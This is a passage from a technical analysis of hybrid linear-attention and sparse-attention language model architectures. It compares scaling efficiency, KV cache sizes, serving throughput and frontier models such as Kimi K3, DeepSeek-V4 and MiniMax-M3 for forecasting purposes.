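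Tuning can matter as much as the choice of layer. Lahoti and colleagues report that, at 1.5 billion parameters, the best version of Mamba-3 beat Gated DeltaNet by an average of 1.8 points and transformers by 2.2. The same version leads Gated DeltaNet by only 0.3 points at 1.3 billion parameters in figures that Siems and colleagues take from the Gated DeltaNet-2 paper. Those figures also include a KDA model with an average of 52.3%. When Siems and colleagues trained their own KDA model, with a slightly different gate, it reached 54.1%. That 1.8-point gap is larger than most of the differences between architectures in the same table, where the transformer result also comes from the earlier paper. A lead of one or two points over a transformer is weak evidence unless one team trained and tuned both models.

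### Why a better layer might change only the coefficient

Merrill and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect a fixed saving. They start from an existing model of scaling in which text prediction consists of a huge number of separate small tasks, some common and most rare. A network learns each task after seeing enough examples of it. The loss falls smoothly because each task is a little rarer than the one learned before it. The exponent therefore depends only on how quickly the tasks become rare, which is a property of the text that no architecture can change.

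They then suppose that an architecture can't properly represent some fraction of the tasks and has to approximate them, which takes more examples. This raises the data coefficient but not the exponent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a transformer can't represent a tenth of the tasks and needs about 48 times as many examples to approximate them, while the hybrid can represent them all. With a data exponent of 0.22, the transformer's coefficient would be 13% higher than the hybrid's, which is the difference they measured.

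The account fits the fixed-exponent result, but two experiments count against state tracking as the cause. Merrill and colleagues trained hybrids whose Gated DeltaNet layers could not swap stored values. These hybrids were much worse at the shell game but predicted benchmark answers just as well, at 0.667 bits per byte against 0.669 for the standard version at 1 billion parameters. Siems and colleagues instead changed KDA so that it could track more kinds of state, and its average score in the purely linear model stayed at 54.1%. Something else about these layers, perhaps more stable training, may explain much of the saving.

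The experiments also don't show that the exponents are the same. In the free fit, the intervals for the exponents are about 0.1 to 0.2 wide. A difference of 0.01 would be too small to detect, but it would matter over several orders of magnitude of compute. The LSTM experiments showed a much larger gap, which a study like this one would have had a better chance of detecting.

### A candidate for a better exponent

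The strongest recent claim of an improved scaling exponent is for a modified transformer. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, divide the network into opening layers, a core and closing layers. They start training with two copies of the core in sequence and duplicate both most of the way through, so the model finishes with four. The idea is that a network learns simple patterns first and needs its full depth only later, so a model that is deep from the start spends compute on layers it can't yet use.

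In a deep transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal that keeps growing, so later layers make less and less difference. Chen and colleagues' second change is to rescale the signal before each copy of the core and before the closing layers, and to add the output of the opening layers back in. This barely affects the running time.

Each design was tuned separately and trained with budgets from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Reducible loss fell with compute C as C^−0.1113 for a standard transformer and C^−0.1168 for the growing model. The standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute as the growing model at the bottom of the range and 1.55 times as much at the top. The rescaling step alone accounted for 1.12× at the bottom and 1.25× at the top. On a second dataset the exponents differed by a similar amount, and the fitted curves give a saving of 1.8× at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP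 and 2.7× at 10^25 FLOP.

On those curves, the saving grows slowly, by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by a factor of about 2.4 over the same increase.

The extrapolation also has less support than it seems to. Chen and colleagues trained one growing model with 7.4 billion parameters at about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and its final loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They didn't train a standard transformer with the same compute, so the 1.8× figure relies on an extrapolated curve for the baseline. If the formula overestimated the new design's loss, it may also have overestimated the standard transformer's.

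The projection to 10^25 FLOP is also uncertain because it depends on how the irreducible loss is treated. Chen and colleagues estimated this loss from the standard transformer and used the same value for every design, so any difference in the shape of the curves shows up as a difference in the exponent. In their second fit, Merrill and colleagues instead fixed the exponents and let the irreducible loss vary. Over a limited range of compute, a slightly lower irreducible loss and a slightly better exponent produce nearly the same curve. The measured savings, which did grow between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, don't depend on which of the two is allowed to vary.

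When Chen and colleagues trained the rescaled transformer with the standard transformer's settings, it kept a fixed advantage but the improvement in the exponent disappeared. Researchers who test a linear layer with a transformer's settings could miss a better exponent in the same way. They could also find an improvement in the exponent that isn't real if the baseline's settings become less suitable as it grows.

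All of these runs used full attention and contexts of 2,048 tokens. Growth and rescaling change the network's depth but not its attention, so developers could in principle apply both to a hybrid. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a hybrid would gain as much.

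## The cost of generating text with long contexts

Hybrids have a larger advantage in generating text than in training. With long contexts, they can be several times as fast as a transformer with full attention. But transformer developers have found other ways to make long-context generation more efficient, and some recent transformers store less per token than the best-known hybrids. Forecasters need to know how much hybrids gain over these newer transformers. That gain is much smaller than the headline figures and in some cases may not exist.

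### Why memory limits the speed

A model has all the tokens of a prompt at the start, so it can process them together. This stage, called prefill, keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. But the model has to write its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip reads the model's parameters and the keys and values of all earlier tokens from its main memory, and does very little arithmetic on each number it reads.

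In ordinary attention, each cached number takes part in one multiplication and one addition per new token. A 16-bit number is two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte. According to *ReplaySSM*, a June 2026 post from the Dao AI Lab, an H100 chip needs about 300 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy. Those units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time during attention. Moving fewer bytes speeds up this step much more than doing fewer operations.

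Developers reduce the time a chip spends reading parameters per reply by generating many replies at once, in a batch. The chip then reads the parameters once per step and uses them for every reply. This doesn't work for the KV caches, because each conversation has its own. As contexts get longer, the caches take up more of the reading time and fill the memory, which limits the batch size. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), a report on a hybrid model, identifies the amount of cache a chip must read as a key factor in decoding speed, and says that this speed often limits reinforcement learning too.

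### The size of the cache

Each head in an attention layer stores a key and a value for every token, so the full cache is:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

Storing the keys and values for 32,768 tokens as 16-bit numbers, in one layer with 32 heads of size 128, takes 2 × 32 × 128 × 32,768 × 2 bytes, or 512 MiB. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. With 8 sets instead of 32, the layer needs 128 MiB.

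Merrill and colleagues report that the same layer uses 16 MiB of memory if it attends only to the last 4,096 tokens, and that a Gated DeltaNet layer uses 1.05 MiB. The Gated DeltaNet layer has 30 heads, each with a state of 96 × 192 numbers.

A transformer with 32 of the grouped-query layers needs 4 GiB of memory per conversation at this length. A three-to-one hybrid needs 1 GiB for its 8 attention layers and 25 MiB for its 24 linear layers.

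| Context (tokens) | Full attention in every layer | Three-to-one hybrid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.5 GiB | 0.15 GiB | 3.3× |
| 32,768 | 4 GiB | 1.02 GiB | 3.9× |
| 1,048,576 | 128 GiB | 32.02 GiB | just under 4× |

The limit is 4×, as it was for training compute, because the hybrid's cache still grows with context length, at a quarter of the transformer's rate. A hybrid with 131,072 tokens of context needs about as much memory as the transformer with 32,768.

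Keeping fewer attention layers would raise the limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, tried several ratios in a small model and compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises with the loss. On their validation text, perplexity was 5.65 with three linear layers per attention layer, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen, compared with 5.77 with attention in every layer. They chose three to one, but the seven-to-one model also had lower perplexity than the all-attention model, and it needed about half the cache of the three-to-one model. A developer who cared mainly about long contexts might therefore accept the seven-to-one ratio. The main risk is worse exact recall, which average perplexity barely reflects.

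Smaller caches let a chip serve more conversations at once. If an H100 with 80 GB of memory runs a model with 7 billion parameters, the parameters take up 14 GB. The remaining 66 GB holds about 15 conversations of 32,768 tokens for the transformer and about 60 for the hybrid. The chip reads nearly all its memory at each step in both cases, so a step takes about the same time, but each step produces four times as many tokens with the hybrid. The fourfold gain is an upper bound because the estimate leaves out working memory and the computation needed to update the states.

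Most of that advantage disappears if the transformer already uses sliding windows in three-quarters of its layers, as Olmo 3 does. The transformer's cache is then about 1.4 GiB and the chip holds about 45 conversations, so the hybrid's gain is 1.3×. At a million tokens, the two caches differ in size by about 1%.

Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters, comes close to the same limit. It has 69 linear layers and 24 layers of multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values for every head. According to a guide from SGLang, an open-source system for running language models, Kimi K3's cache takes 27 KB per token and would take an estimated 105 KB, 3.9 times as much, if all 93 layers used MLA.

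The linear layers' states take up a fixed amount of memory, however long the conversation is. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 54 MB per conversation on each of eight chips, as much as the cache for 2,000 tokens. The hybrid therefore needs more memory than the all-attention version would in conversations shorter than about 700 tokens.

### Measured speeds

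Zhang and colleagues compared Kimi Linear, a hybrid, with a transformer that used latent attention in every layer, after training both on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The two ran at similar speeds with a context of 4,000 tokens. Kimi Linear generated text about 4 times as fast at 128,000 tokens and about 6 times as fast at a million, where it took 1.84 milliseconds per token against the transformer's 11.48. The speedup at a million tokens is larger than the fourfold reduction in cache size, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the larger batches that a smaller cache allows.

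Pure linear models have no growing cache, and their measured advantage is larger relative to the length of the text. The Mamba-3 team ran 128 conversations at once on a single H100, with a prompt and a reply of equal length in each. *Mamba-3 Part 1* lists the total times in seconds for Llama-3.2-1B, a small transformer from Meta, and the basic version of Mamba-3:

| Tokens in prompt and in reply | Transformer, total | Mamba-3, total | Transformer, prompt only | Mamba-3, prompt only |
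|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.45 | 4.39 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 4,096 | 58.64 | 35.11 | 2.08 | 4.01 |
| 16,384 | 976.50 | 140.61 | 12.17 | 16.22 |

Mamba-3 was almost 7 times as fast as the transformer overall at the longest length. But the transformer read the prompt faster at every length, and about twice as fast at lengths up to 4,096 tokens. An AI agent that reads long files and writes short commands would therefore get a much smaller speedup from Mamba-3.

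The batch size also puts the transformer at a disadvantage. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 8 key-value heads of size 64, so by the cache formula each conversation needs 1 GiB at 32,768 tokens. The 128 conversations would need 128 GiB, far more than the chip has. The transformer probably couldn't run them all together to the end, in which case some of the sevenfold gap would come from conversations waiting for memory. That is a real drawback of a large cache, but the gap would be smaller on chips with more memory.

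### When the fixed state becomes the bottleneck

A fixed state doesn't grow with the context, but the chip has to read it, update it and write it back for every token. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026), the October paper that followed the June post, timed this in Nemotron-3-Super, an NVIDIA hybrid with 120 billion parameters. On one B300 chip with a batch of 256, updating the states took longer than any other part of the work, including attention, until the context reached about 100,000 tokens.

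The model has five Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Each Mamba-2 layer has a 4 MiB state, about as large as an attention layer's 8-bit cache for 8,000 tokens. The chip reads and writes the state but only reads the cache, so the five states cause about as much memory traffic as one attention layer's cache for 80,000 tokens. Liou and colleagues suggest that the measured crossover came later because engineers have put more effort into optimising attention.

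They reduce the traffic by writing the state less often. The chip keeps an older copy of the state and a short list of the inputs that have arrived since. It computes each output from both, and updates the stored copy only once every 16 tokens. The outputs are the same apart from small rounding differences. With this method and a batch size of 256, four hybrids generated text 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast as they did on a tuned version of vLLM, a widely used system for running models. There was almost no gain with a single conversation.

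The stored inputs also help with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one step. When the main model rejects a token, an attention layer ignores that part of its cache, but a linear layer has already mixed the token into its state and can't remove it. vLLM therefore saves a copy of the state for every proposed token. This uses so much memory and traffic that, for one of the models at a batch size of 512, speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding. Liou and colleagues' method instead drops the rejected inputs from the list. Its throughput was about 1.8 times that of vLLM's speculative decoding on two models with about 120 billion parameters.

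Linear states are also harder to store in fewer bits. A rounding error in a KV cache affects only what the model reads from that entry, but an error in a state carries over into every later update. When Liou and colleagues kept the states in a 4-bit format, average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell by 13 points. The loss was concentrated in the longest answers. When they used the 4-bit copy only for outputs and a 16-bit copy for updates, the loss was 2.4 points.

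Older speed tests understate what hybrids can do because they predate these gains. Much of the time and memory needed to generate text depends on code that engineers are still improving. LMSYS already uses the method for Kimi K3. It left the time per step unchanged but freed enough memory to run several times as many conversations at once with speculative decoding.

### Transformers with smaller caches

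Grouped queries and latent attention shrink the data a transformer stores for each token, while sparse attention cuts how much of that data the chip has to read. In the version DeepSeek introduced in 2025, a small "indexer" gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and the attention layer then reads only the highest-scoring ones. The business technology site Verdict reports that this allowed DeepSeek to roughly halve its prices.

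DeepSeek-V4 also cuts storage. Its layers merge groups of 4 or 128 tokens into single entries, each a weighted average with learned weights. At a million tokens of context, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model does 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and stores 10% as much, although it uses more parameters per token. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model's cache is about 2% of the size that a common grouped-query design would need. That design has 8 key-value heads of size 128 and uses 16-bit numbers, like the 32-layer example above. A three-to-one hybrid built from those layers would still need 25% as much storage as the grouped-query design.

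*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a transformer with a still smaller cache. Groups of its 40 layers share one set of stored entries, and some layers also reuse an earlier layer's choice of which entries to read. The entries are mostly 4-bit numbers, and DeepSeek trained the model with that format to limit the loss of accuracy. The part of the cache that grows with the context takes 890 bytes per token, or under 1 GiB for a million tokens. Lengthening the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter, by DeepSeek's count, which treats each low-precision operation as a fraction of a 16-bit one.

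Kimi K3 caches about 30 times as much data per token as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison is rough because Kimi K3 is a much larger model with more than twice as many layers, and its cache figure doesn't assume 4-bit storage. A smaller cache may also lose details that a larger one would keep. Still, DeepSeek reports that the two models perform comparably on reasoning tests, and a factor of 30 is large enough that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

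Hybrids can adopt most of these improvements in their remaining attention layers. Kimi K3 already uses latent attention, and *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) shows how to store its latent cache in 4 bits instead of 8. The same amount of memory then holds 47% to 49% more tokens. That is well short of double, probably partly because the memory also holds the linear layers' states, which don't shrink. On DeepSeek-R1, an older transformer without such states, the 4-bit cache raised throughput per chip by up to 2.3×.

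As attention caches shrink, replacing attention layers saves less memory. Kimi K3's linear states occupy 54 MB on each chip, enough to hold DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache for about 61,000 tokens. A hybrid would therefore need smaller states or much longer contexts to use less memory than a transformer like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The measured speedups don't show how a hybrid would compare with the best transformer of late 2026. Kimi Linear's baseline used latent attention but read the whole cache, and Mamba-3's used only grouped queries. A fair test would compare a hybrid with a transformer that uses compressed, sparse attention, with both trained at the same size on the same data and run with well-optimised code. Until someone publishes such a test, forecasters should treat the sixfold and sevenfold figures as gains over older designs, and assume that switching from the best transformers to hybrids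 would give somewhere between no speedup and about 2×. That range is a judgement based on the cache sizes, and the gain at very long contexts could fall outside it.

### Subquadratic's claim

DeepSeek's indexer avoids most of the compute-heavy reading but, in the original design, still scores every earlier token for each new one. Each score takes little compute, but the total work of scoring grows with the square of the text's length. Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, says its sparse attention method selects tokens without this quadratic growth, and that its model can therefore handle 12 million tokens.

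Appen, a data company, tested the model and reported near-perfect retrieval at 6 and 12 million tokens and coding scores near those of leading models. According to Verdict, a former OpenAI researcher called the model "almost surely a sparse attention fine tune" of an existing open model, and the model's developer has since conceded that it did not train the model from scratch. The claim about linear selection remains unverified. Appen's retrieval scores are weak evidence for it, because a model can find facts in a long text whether its selection step is linear or quadratic. Measurements of time and memory at several lengths would be better evidence.

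Even if the claim is right, it matters mainly for texts longer than most models now accept. If the extra computation in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* keeps growing in proportion to the context, it equals a quarter of the remaining computation per generated token at a million tokens and about three times the remaining computation at 12 million. Removing all of it would make generation at most 1.25 times as efficient at a million tokens and about 4 times as efficient at 12 million. Subquadratic's model also still uses a form of attention, so its success would be evidence for improving the transformer rather than replacing it with a state space model.

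### Price per token

Forecasts of AI adoption often start from the price of a given level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cost of running open models falls 3.22× a year. At that rate, a design that halved the cost of generation would equal about seven months of the trend, and a sixfold cut would equal about a year and a half.

Those figures apply only to long contexts. Kimi Linear was no faster than its baseline at 4,000 tokens, so it would do little to lower the price of short chats. The average price across all uses would fall by less than the price of long agent tasks, so forecasters interested in agents would do better to track the price of those tasks if they can.

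Price trends carry the same risk of double counting as trends in training efficiency, because developers adopted latent and sparse attention while prices were falling. Prices also include the seller's margin, so they can change without any change in efficiency. DeepSeek's price cut is good evidence that sparse attention made its models cheaper to run, but weak evidence of exactly how much cheaper.

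### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models can generate many tokens before they answer. In Liou and colleagues' tests on GPQA-Diamond, the longest quarter of Nemotron-3-Super's answers had a median length of 61,000 tokens. At that length, a hybrid has a much smaller cache than a transformer with full attention, but updating its states still takes more time than attention.

Reinforcement learning repeats this cost during training, for every attempt at a task. How much a faster design helps depends on the share of training time that goes to generation. If generation takes up a share g of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole stage speeds up by:

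1 / (1 − g + g/s)

As a made-up example, if generating text takes 70% of the stage's time (g) and becomes 3 times as fast (s), the whole stage runs about 1.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast generation would make the stage only 3.3 times as fast, because model updates would take as long as before.

Most of this speedup, like Mamba-2's hardware gains, would not change the FLOP needed for each episode. A developer could run more episodes per day on the same chips, which would appear in the data as growth in physical compute.

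### The number of AI workers

Some forecasts estimate how many AI workers a given number of chips could run, because many AIs doing research might speed up AI development. A simple estimate multiplies the number of chips by the number of conversations each can handle at once at an acceptable speed.

In the earlier example, with 32,768 tokens per conversation, a million H100s could run about 15 million workers as transformers with full attention, 45 million as transformers with mostly sliding windows, or 60 million as hybrids. Hybrids therefore allow 4× as many workers as full attention, but only 1.3× as many as mostly sliding windows. A forecaster who assumes today's workers use full attention could credit hybrids with savings that many transformers already have.

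The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to read input. Agents read long files, search results and the output of other programs, often many times in one task. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for this pattern. It activates 8 billion parameters for most tokens it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which nearly halves the computation for reading. Savings like this could increase the number of AI workers even if generation speed stayed the same. The number could also rise by less than expected if a model that generates text faster is slow at reading, as Mamba-3 was in its developers' own test.

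Agents also pause while they wait for other programs, and the system has to store their caches during the pause or recompute them afterwards. DeepSeek reduced the data that V4.1-Flash keeps in ordinary memory or on disk between requests to about an eighth of what the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model needs. When two requests begin with the same text, a system can reuse the KV cache for that text, but it can't run a linear layer's state backwards to the point where the requests diverge. LMSYS saves copies of Kimi K3's state at intervals and recomputes from the nearest copy before that point.

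### Moving chips from generation to training

A developer that generates text more efficiently could also move some of its chips from generation to training. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers rarely publish how they divide their chips. Halving the compute needed for generation would allow 1.25 times as much training compute if generation uses a third of a company's compute, and twice as much if it uses two-thirds.

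Training compute is growing 5× a year, so these gains are equivalent to about seven weeks and five months of growth, respectively. Both estimates depend on the company continuing to generate the same amount of text, and on the efficiency gain applying to all of it rather than only to long contexts.

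## What happened when hybrid models reached frontier size

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, showed that a hybrid with trillions of parameters can come close to the best closed models. Moonshot reports that it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, released a year earlier. That is close to the usual rate of progress, and the linear layers probably account for less than half of the gain.

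### Adoption from 2024 to 2026

| Model | Developer | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs | March 2024 | 52 billion | 12 billion | Mamba |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax | January 2025 | 456 billion | 46 billion | Lightning Attention |
| Nemotron-H | NVIDIA | March 2025 | up to 56 billion | all | Mamba-2 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | September 2025 | 80 billion | 3 billion | Gated DeltaNet |
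| Granite 4.0 | IBM | October 2025 | up to 32 billion | 9 billion | Mamba-2 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | Gated DeltaNet |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Kimi Delta Attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | August 2026 | 320 billion | 18 billion | Kimi Delta Attention |

Ring-2.5-1T, which SemiAnalysis (2026) also lists as a hybrid in *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, reached a trillion parameters before Kimi K3. But several of K3's main open rivals, including DeepSeek-V4, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.2, are transformers with sparse attention.

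Some developers now combine linear layers with sparse attention. Z.ai kept the GLM-5.2 architecture for its flagship, GLM-5.3, but the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 linear layers and 11 sparse attention layers, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources 'Ox Alpha' model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reports that the Flash model is ten times as cost-efficient as its predecessor. The new layers don't account for all of that gain, because the model also activates fewer than half as many parameters per token as GLM-5.2. Moonshot made a similar change in November 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it keeps K3's 69 linear layers, but its other 24 layers now read at most 2,048 selected tokens instead of the whole context.

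Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release enough detail to show whether their best models contain linear layers, so the adoption record covers only open models. Some closed developers may already use hybrids, in which case their recent progress already includes any efficiency gains from them.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, built one of the largest early hybrids and then abandoned the design. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes early experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, which compared hybrids that used linear attention with hybrids that used sliding windows. MiniMax left out windows longer than 1,024 tokens because they made training slower than linear attention did. It chose linear attention for most layers of MiniMax-Text-01. But MiniMax-M2, a 230-billion-parameter model released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers.

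Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax (2025) published on 30 October. The earlier hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. The team designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to do as well as full attention on them. But they didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses they hadn't found.

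Sun also describes practical problems. Many linear layers spend so much time moving data that much of a chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused, even in training. MiniMax's previous model, M1, had serious trouble with numerical precision during reinforcement learning. For serving, the company lacked good ways to store linear states in low precision, reuse work on repeated prompts, and combine linear layers with speculative decoding. Sun thought these three problems looked solvable.

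Sun expected efficient attention to save compute, but thought other methods would probably work better for developers who wanted to train on fewer tokens. Olmo Hybrid, which uses a newer linear layer called Gated DeltaNet, later reached its transformer counterpart's loss with 35% fewer tokens. MiniMax may therefore have underestimated what newer linear layers could offer.

Neither Sun nor the later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), gives figures for the linear hybrid's weakness in multi-hop reasoning. The report's detailed results come from a different experiment, in which MiniMax took models with full attention, gave some layers sliding windows and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens:

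| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt, one direction | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software tasks), after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |

The losses were largest on long texts, and the sliding-window version even did better on some agent tests. These results are weak evidence about linear layers, because linear layers can carry information from beyond a fixed window. The results also come from converted models. Sun believes the attention patterns used for retrieval form early in pretraining and are hard to change later, so a hybrid trained from the start might have done better.

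MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again, this time to sparse attention rather than linear layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes MiniMax-M3, which has about 428 billion parameters (23 billion active) and uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. The method divides the context into blocks of 128 tokens, gives each block a quick relevance score and applies ordinary attention to 16 of them. Each group of attention heads therefore attends to at most 2,048 tokens, but the compute needed for scoring still grows with the square of the text length.

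In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this design in a 109-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. It performed about as well as a model using grouped-query attention. At a million tokens, it processed prompts 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast. The generation speedup is similar to Kimi Linear's sixfold speedup, though the baselines and hardware differ. Lai and colleagues chose sparse attention partly to reuse as much existing software and hardware infrastructure as possible. MiniMax's record is good evidence that switching to linear layers was difficult in 2025, but only weak evidence that hybrids learn worse at scale.

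### Kimi K3 and its rivals

Kimi K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. It uses softmax attention in every layer (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). In K3, Moonshot replaced softmax attention with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) in about three-quarters of the layers. Every fourth layer still has full attention, and so does the last.

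Moonshot made many other changes at the same time. K3 has no positional encoding, the signal that normally marks each token's position in a transformer's input. The gradual decay in the linear layers helps the model distinguish recent tokens from older ones, so Moonshot did not have to rescale a positional signal to reach a context of a million tokens. Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on earlier parts of the network, instead of receiving a single running sum of their outputs. K3 also activates 16 of 896 experts for each token, compared with 8 of 384 in K2.

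K3 trailed the two best closed models at its release. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, which put it fourth of 580 models on its Intelligence Index. The other scores below are from Moonshot's model card:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | 57.1 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 55.7 |
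| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 67.7 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |

The AA-LCR result matters most for the question MiniMax raised, because a fixed-size memory should cause the most trouble on long texts. K3 scored highest on AA-LCR among the six models on its model card. On BrowseComp, Moonshot normally shortens the context once it passes 300,000 tokens. When K3 used its full million-token window instead, its score fell only from 91.2 to 90.4. These results suggest that a well-trained hybrid need not be poor at using long contexts. They don't show that linear layers improve that ability, since K3's 24 full attention layers still had access to every token.

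A developer could also reach this level without a hybrid. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 later nearly tied K3 on the Intelligence Index. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, a transformer with roughly a quarter of K3's parameters.

### What the 2.5× gain contains

The technical report *Kimi K3* describes a gain of about 2.5× in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2. Moonshot fitted a scaling curve to each model's recipe and found that the K3 recipe needs 2.5 times less training compute to reach the same validation loss. This compute-equivalent gain is the combined effect of linear attention, Attention Residuals, the new expert design, and changes to the training method and data.

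No published ablation of K3 isolates the effect of its linear layers. The closest evidence is a small-scale comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which a KDA hybrid had a loss about 0.02 nats lower than a model with attention in every layer. In the 1-billion-parameter models of Bae and colleagues, a similar reduction took about 1.2 times as much compute. The ratio would be different for K3, but 1.2× is within the 1.1× to 1.5× range from other comparisons of hybrids with transformers.

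The choice of linear layer matters too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another three-to-one hybrid, reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 in experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues gained about as much by replacing most of their full attention with KDA. Losses on different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but choosing a better linear layer may lower the loss as much as switching to a hybrid does.

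Some of the other changes have separate estimates. SemiAnalysis reports that the version of Attention Residuals designed for large models improves compute efficiency by 1.25×. Raschka puts its training overhead at about 4%.

*论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of Chinese notes on the K2 report, gives figures from Moonshot's earlier experiments on expert sparsity, which is the total number of experts divided by the number active for each token. Reaching a loss of 1.5 took 1.69 times less compute at a sparsity of 48 than at 8, and 1.15 times less than at 32. K2 has a sparsity of 48 and K3 has 56. If the same pattern continued, the increase from 48 to 56 would reduce compute by only about 5%, though this leaves out the other changes to K3's experts.

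Multiplying 1.2× for linear layers, 1.25× for Attention Residuals and 1.05× for sparsity gives about 1.6×. Data, training methods and the remaining changes would have to supply another 1.6× to reach 2.5×. On a logarithmic scale, the linear layers would account for about a fifth of the total gain. If they saved 1.5× instead, their share would be 44%. This estimate is rough, partly because gains measured separately usually shrink when developers combine them.

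### A year of ordinary progress

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026. A 2.5× gain over a year means the compute needed for a given loss halved about every nine months. That rate is close to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of about 3× a year, so K3 seems to continue the trend.

If hybrids had instead added their savings to an otherwise unchanged trend, other improvements would have supplied 3× and linear layers another 1.2× to 1.5×, for a total of 3.6× to 4.5×. Moonshot's figure is lower, which fits the idea that new architectures are among the improvements that sustain the trend. But Ho and colleagues' estimate is so uncertain that one pair of models can't rule out the possibility that hybrids added to it.

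The two rates also measure different things. Ho and colleagues' rate covers models by many developers, while Moonshot compared two of its own recipes on its own validation data. A single company can beat the field's average for a year by adopting methods its competitors have already published, or fall behind it by starting from an unusually efficient model. The release dates also only roughly indicate the time between the two designs. And since Moonshot changed its training data, some of the lower loss could come from training text that more closely resembles the validation set.

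Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year is an even less suitable comparison because it includes post-training. Comparing pretraining losses leaves out whatever K3's extensive reinforcement learning added.

Efficiency was also only part of the difference between K2 and K3. K3 activates 3.25 times as many parameters per token, so training it on the same number of tokens would take about 3.25 times as much compute. Even if the number of tokens didn't increase, growth in physical compute contributed more than the whole 2.5× efficiency gain, and far more than the linear layers did.

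### Kernels and serving software

Linear layers need their own low-level code, called kernels. The simplest implementation of KDA updates its state one token at a time, so a million-token text takes a million consecutive steps. These small updates can't use a chip's matrix units, which on an H100 are roughly 15 times as fast as its general-purpose cores. Moonshot's kernel processes 16 tokens per step as matrix multiplications, which cuts the million steps to 62,500. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot has published this kernel for reading prompts, but not its own kernels for the backward pass in training or for generating text.

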